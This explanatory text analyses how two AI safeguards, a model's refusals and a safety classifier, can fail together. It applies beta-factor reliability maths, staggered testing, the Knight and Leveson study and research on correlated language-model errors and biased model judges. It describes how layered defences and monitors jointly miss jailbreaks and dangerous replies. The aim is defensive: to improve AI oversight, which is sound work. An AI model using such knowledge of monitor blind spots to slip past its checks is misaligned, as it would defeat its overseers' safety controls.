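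The two safeguards can also fail at the same time for one shared reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the company built the classifier from the same base model as the assistant, for example, an update to that model could weaken both.

### The beta factor

Suppose that each of two safeguards breaks at a rate λ of 0.01 per week in a given behaviour group, and that the company tests both at an interval τ of four weeks. Each safeguard is then broken λτ/2, or 2%, of the time.

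Multiplying 2% by 2% gives 0.04%, which is too low even if the safeguards break independently. Because the company tests them on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before that day. After t weeks, each is broken with probability λt, and both are with probability (λt)². The average of (λt)² over the whole interval is

(λτ)²/3

or 0.053%.

To include shared faults, engineers use the beta factor, β. The 61508 Association's *Staggered Proof Testing Coefficients* (2024), from an industry group named after the standard IEC 61508, defines it as the fraction of failures that affect all the components at once. Separate faults then arrive in each safeguard at the rate (1 − β)λ. Shared faults arrive at the rate βλ and last as long as faults in a single component would:

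average probability that both are broken ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With β = 0.1, the first term is 0.043% and the second is 0.2%, for a total of 0.24%. Shared faults make up only a tenth of each safeguard's faults but contribute about four fifths of the total.

Adding safeguards doesn't help much. A third safeguard with the same failure rate would reduce the first term almost to zero, but if the shared faults disabled it too, the total would still be 0.20%.

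When the safeguards have different failure rates, *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* (Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck, 2016) multiplies β by the lower rate, because shared faults can't be more frequent than all the faults of the more reliable component. If the classifier broke 0.002 times a week, the shared term would fall from 0.2% to 0.04%, assuming β stayed the same. But if the company made the classifier more reliable by removing faults that affect only the classifier, β would rise, because a larger fraction of the remaining faults would be common to both safeguards.

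The supplier has no industry data on β, so it has to estimate β from faults in its own safeguards. It shouldn't count only the cases in which a dangerous reply reached a user, because both safeguards failed in all of those. Suppose separate tests have found 15 faults in each safeguard, including three that affected both. That suggests a β of 0.2, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.48. The probability that both safeguards are broken could then be from 0.13% to nearly 1%.

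### Testing the safeguards alternately

The company can reduce this probability by staggering its tests, without running more of them. It tests a group's refusals in one week and the classifier two weeks later, so it still tests each one every four weeks. To test the refusals, it records whether the model refused, regardless of what the classifier did afterwards. To test the classifier, it feeds in dangerous replies that it has on file.

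Just after a test of the refusals, the classifier has gone τ/2 weeks without one. A further t weeks later, the probability that separate faults have broken both is λt × λ(t + τ/2). The average of this until the classifier's test is 5(λτ)²/24. In the other half of the cycle the safeguards swap places, so the average is the same. If either test can reveal a shared fault, the company has a chance to find one every τ/2 weeks, and shared faults last only τ/4 on average:

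average probability that both are broken ≈ 5((1 − β)λτ)²/24 + βλτ/4

For β = 0.1, this gives 0.027% + 0.1%, or about 0.13%. The table shows the totals for other values of β.

| β | Both tested on the same day | Tested alternately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053% | 0.033% |
| 0.01 | 0.072% | 0.043% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 0.13% |
| 0.2 | 0.43% | 0.22% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.51% |

Contini, Copelli and colleagues (2013), in *IEC 61508*, found similar reductions using software for analysing safety systems. For β between 1% and 20%, alternating the tests nearly halved the probability with two components and cut it by two thirds with three. They also point out that the standard's formulas rest on an unstated assumption that the components are tested at the same time or in immediate succession.

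The reduction from alternating the tests depends on both being able to reveal a shared fault. Suppose an update makes both safeguards miss dangerous material in Polish, but the company tests the classifier only with dangerous replies in English. That test can't reveal the fault, so the fault lasts until the next test of the refusals. If all shared faults were like this, the total would be 0.23%, almost as high as without alternation.

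A shared fault is worse if neither test can reveal it. For example, a routing error might send some customers to an old model and skip the classifier, and the company's tests would miss this if they run each safeguard on a separate copy. If all shared faults are of this kind and only the yearly outside exercise finds them, both safeguards are broken 2.6% of the time, compared with 2% for one safeguard with a good test and no backup.

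Real tests fall in between. If the regular tests reveal 80% of all faults and the yearly exercise finds the rest, the probability is about 1.1% with simultaneous tests and 1.0% with alternating ones. Contini and colleagues likewise found that, without shared faults, the gain from alternating fell from 38% with complete tests to 16% at 90% coverage and 5% at 70%. The supplier would therefore do better to improve the coverage of its regular tests before alternating them.

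When a test finds a fault in one safeguard, the company should test the other the same day. Repairing the first restores some protection, but if the second has the same fault, there is no backup until someone repairs it too.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared failures by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. A computer would run all the versions and take a majority vote. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. The calculations behind this method assumed that the versions would fail independently.

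Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on another million tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

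The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The students' universities made little difference. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 tests, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

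About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The cosine mistake made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times. The number of shared mistakes is therefore a poor guide to the number of joint failures.

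The study covered one small task, and most of the students had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. The study concluded only that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than the calculation for independent failures predicts, and didn't claim that multiple versions are useless.

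### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. They imagine a large population of programmers and define the difficulty of an input, θ, as the proportion whose programs fail on it. For a given input, two programs picked at random both fail with probability θ². Over all inputs, the average is

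probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 2% of dangerous requests are disguised, and each of the supplier's two safeguards misses half of those and none of the others. Each safeguard then misses 1% of dangerous requests overall. Even if they miss disguised requests independently of each other, both miss a quarter of the disguised requests, or 0.5% of all dangerous requests. This is 50 times the 0.01% found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

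The formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe an extension by Littlewood and Miller for programs developed by different methods. The extension replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. The probability of a joint failure can then be lower than the product of the two failure rates.

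The pharmacy could aim for this. Its model may miss an overdose mentioned after forty exchanges about hay fever. A filter that reads each message separately isn't affected by the length of the chat, so it may catch what the model misses. But the model may recognise an overdose that is clear only from several messages together, which the filter will miss.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

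The most direct evidence on AI safeguards comes from tests of layered defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises an earlier study of seven defences, including filters, a safety classifier and probes of the model's internal activity. In all 15 pairs the researchers could measure, the defences tended to fail together, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Most of this association disappeared when the researchers compared prompts of similar difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts.

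To see what such a correlation means, take two safeguards that each miss a share p of requests. If the correlation between their misses is φ, both miss

p² + φp(1 − p)

With p = 1%, the probability that both components fail is 0.31% at a correlation of 0.30 and 0.75% at a correlation of 0.75. The study used one target model and an attacker who adapted to the defences, so these correlations may not hold for the supplier's traffic. But even a much weaker correlation would account for most of the result, because p² is only 0.01%.

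In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice exam question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

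Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Both studies predate the current models, but the trend gives no reason to expect newer ones to be more diverse.

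The supplier can't use Kim and colleagues' 60% as a value for β, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and the supplier needs to know how often both are wrong. Goel and colleagues adjust their similarity measure for accuracy, because accurate models agree on most questions anyway. For example, two independent safeguards that each catch 99% of dangerous requests will both be right or both be wrong 98% of the time. In the example with disguised requests, the figure is only one percentage point higher, although joint failures are 50 times as common.

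Similar results come from other kinds of question:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Typical correlations between human forecasters are 0.1 to 0.3. Surprising events make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, so part of the 0.77 may come from the events themselves.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

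The Colombian result is less discouraging for safeguards than for exams. A vote can't pick out the one model that has the right answer, but a company can block a reply if any one classifier flags it, so only one classifier has to catch a dangerous reply. This rule also blocks every harmless reply that any classifier flags.

### Shared causes in AI safeguards

The supplier can look for common causes by asking what its safeguards, and the tests of them, have in common.

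| Shared cause | What could go wrong | Why a test could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One base model | The assistant and the classifier both fail to recognise the same slang for a drug | The test items don't include that slang |
| Common training data | Both learned from examples that contained little Polish | The same team wrote the test items |
| A common update | New software cuts off long texts before either safeguard has read the end | The separate tests use short texts |
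| A judge from the assistant's model family | The judge passes the dangerous replies that the assistant should have refused to write | The judge scores every test |

A faulty judge makes the test miss the same cases as the safeguard, although the judge itself doesn't let any dangerous reply through. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and accuracy explained only part of this. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen 41%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge that makes the same mistake will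 accept the wrong answer.

These judges marked exam answers, so the bias may be smaller when a judge has clear rules for spotting dangerous help, but it could still badly distort a test's result. Suppose the assistant fails on nine of a group's 300 items and the judge passes all nine. The company records no failures and puts the failure rate below 1%, when it is really about 3%. Specialists would have to read about 85 of the 300 replies, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the nine. Choosing a judge from another company helps, but the evidence on shared errors suggests it won't remove the problem.

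### Faults across groups and faults across safeguards

A shared cause can make a fault easier to find. If an update damages one behaviour group, there is a 25% chance that the next weekly round of 12 groups includes it. If it damages four of the 48 groups, scattered at random, the chance that the round includes at least one is

1 − (36/48 × 35/47 × 34/46 × 33/45) ≈ 70%

On average, the company first tests a damaged group after about 0.9 weeks instead of two.

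But a fault that disables both safeguards does much more harm before that test. In the earlier example of a group with 500 dangerous requests a week, one broken safeguard let through about 100 before the next test. If both safeguards stop working in four such groups, 2,000 dangerous requests succeed each week. Even if the company repairs all four groups as soon as it finds the fault in one, about 1,700 will have succeeded, 17 times as many as with one broken safeguard, although the company finds this fault in less than half the time.

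The two faults also require different tests. Testing the classifier separately shows when the company has lost its backup, while tests of the whole chain, from the user's message to the reply on the screen, find faults that bypass both safeguards, such as a routing error.

### Choosing safeguards that differ

Small differences in how people build two components probably won't make their failures independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults that cause joint failures and concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce such faults. Kim and colleagues' larger dataset suggests something similar for language models. Otherwise comparable models gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and about 8 points more often if they shared an architecture, but most of the agreement remained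 when they shared neither.

A safeguard that works differently from the model, such as a permission check in ordinary code or a pharmacist who reads the conversation, is probably less likely to fail on the same inputs. Different methods can still share a weakness, such as a misspelt drug name that may defeat both a model and a word search.

The company should therefore choose its second safeguard by how well it catches the first one's failures. Suppose classifier A misses 1% of the dangerous replies in a general test, but 20% of those that the company's own model writes. For classifier B, the figures are 3% and 5%. B does worse in the general test, but it would let through only a quarter as many of the model's dangerous replies.

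It also helps to update the two safeguards on different dates, with a round of tests in between. If both updates are faulty, the company has a chance to find the first fault while the other safeguard still works. This isn't possible if both safeguards depend on the same base model and the company has to replace it in one step.

Repairs can also make safeguards more alike. Popov and Littlewood model two programs whose developers fix every fault that a set of tests reveals. If both programs come from the same population, using one set for both leaves more joint failures, on average, than using a separate set of the same size for each. But if tests are hard to write and easy to run, developers may do better to run both sets on both programs, because this removes more faults from each. The supplier is probably in that position. It can use every known failure to improve both safeguards, as long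 as it doesn't assume that their remaining failures are independent.

### Measuring joint failures

The company can send the same requests through both safeguards and count how often both fail, instead of multiplying their separate failure rates. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) likewise argues that testers have to score every jailbreak defence on the same prompts, because in real use a single prompt has to get past all of them.

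In the supplier's earlier test of 300 requests, the model failed to refuse ten, and the classifier missed two of those ten replies. If the classifier misses only 1% of the replies in the company's file, multiplying the two failure rates gives one successful request in 3,000. The actual rate in the test was two in 300, which is 20 times as high. With only ten replies to go on, the classifier's true miss rate on such replies could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Even 3% is well above 1%, so the replies in the file are probably easier to catch than the ones the model writes. The company can get a better estimate by saving the model's failures from every round and running the classifier on all of them.

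Measuring joint failures directly takes many requests when they are very rare. The company would need 29,956 requests without a joint failure to support a limit of 0.01%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for the extremely low failure rates that aircraft require, and that the arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence are too weak.

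Counting disagreements between two safeguards takes less specialist time, because specialists read only the replies that only one of them flags. But this method misses every dangerous reply that both pass. Popov and Littlewood show that, in the worst case, fixing the disagreements makes each program more reliable without making the pair any safer. In that case, programs that fail together always give the same wrong output. The supplier's retest after a classifier change has this weakness, so it includes 600 replies that specialists already know to be dangerous.

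The pharmacy can learn something from far fewer tests if it records what the model and the filter each did. Suppose the model and the filter each miss six of 60 overdose conversations. If their misses were unrelated, they would have fewer than one in common on average, and four or more in only about one of every 2,300 such sets of 60. If they share four, the pharmacists should read those four conversations first. All four might be about a child, for example, which would show the pharmacy a situation that neither safeguard can handle.
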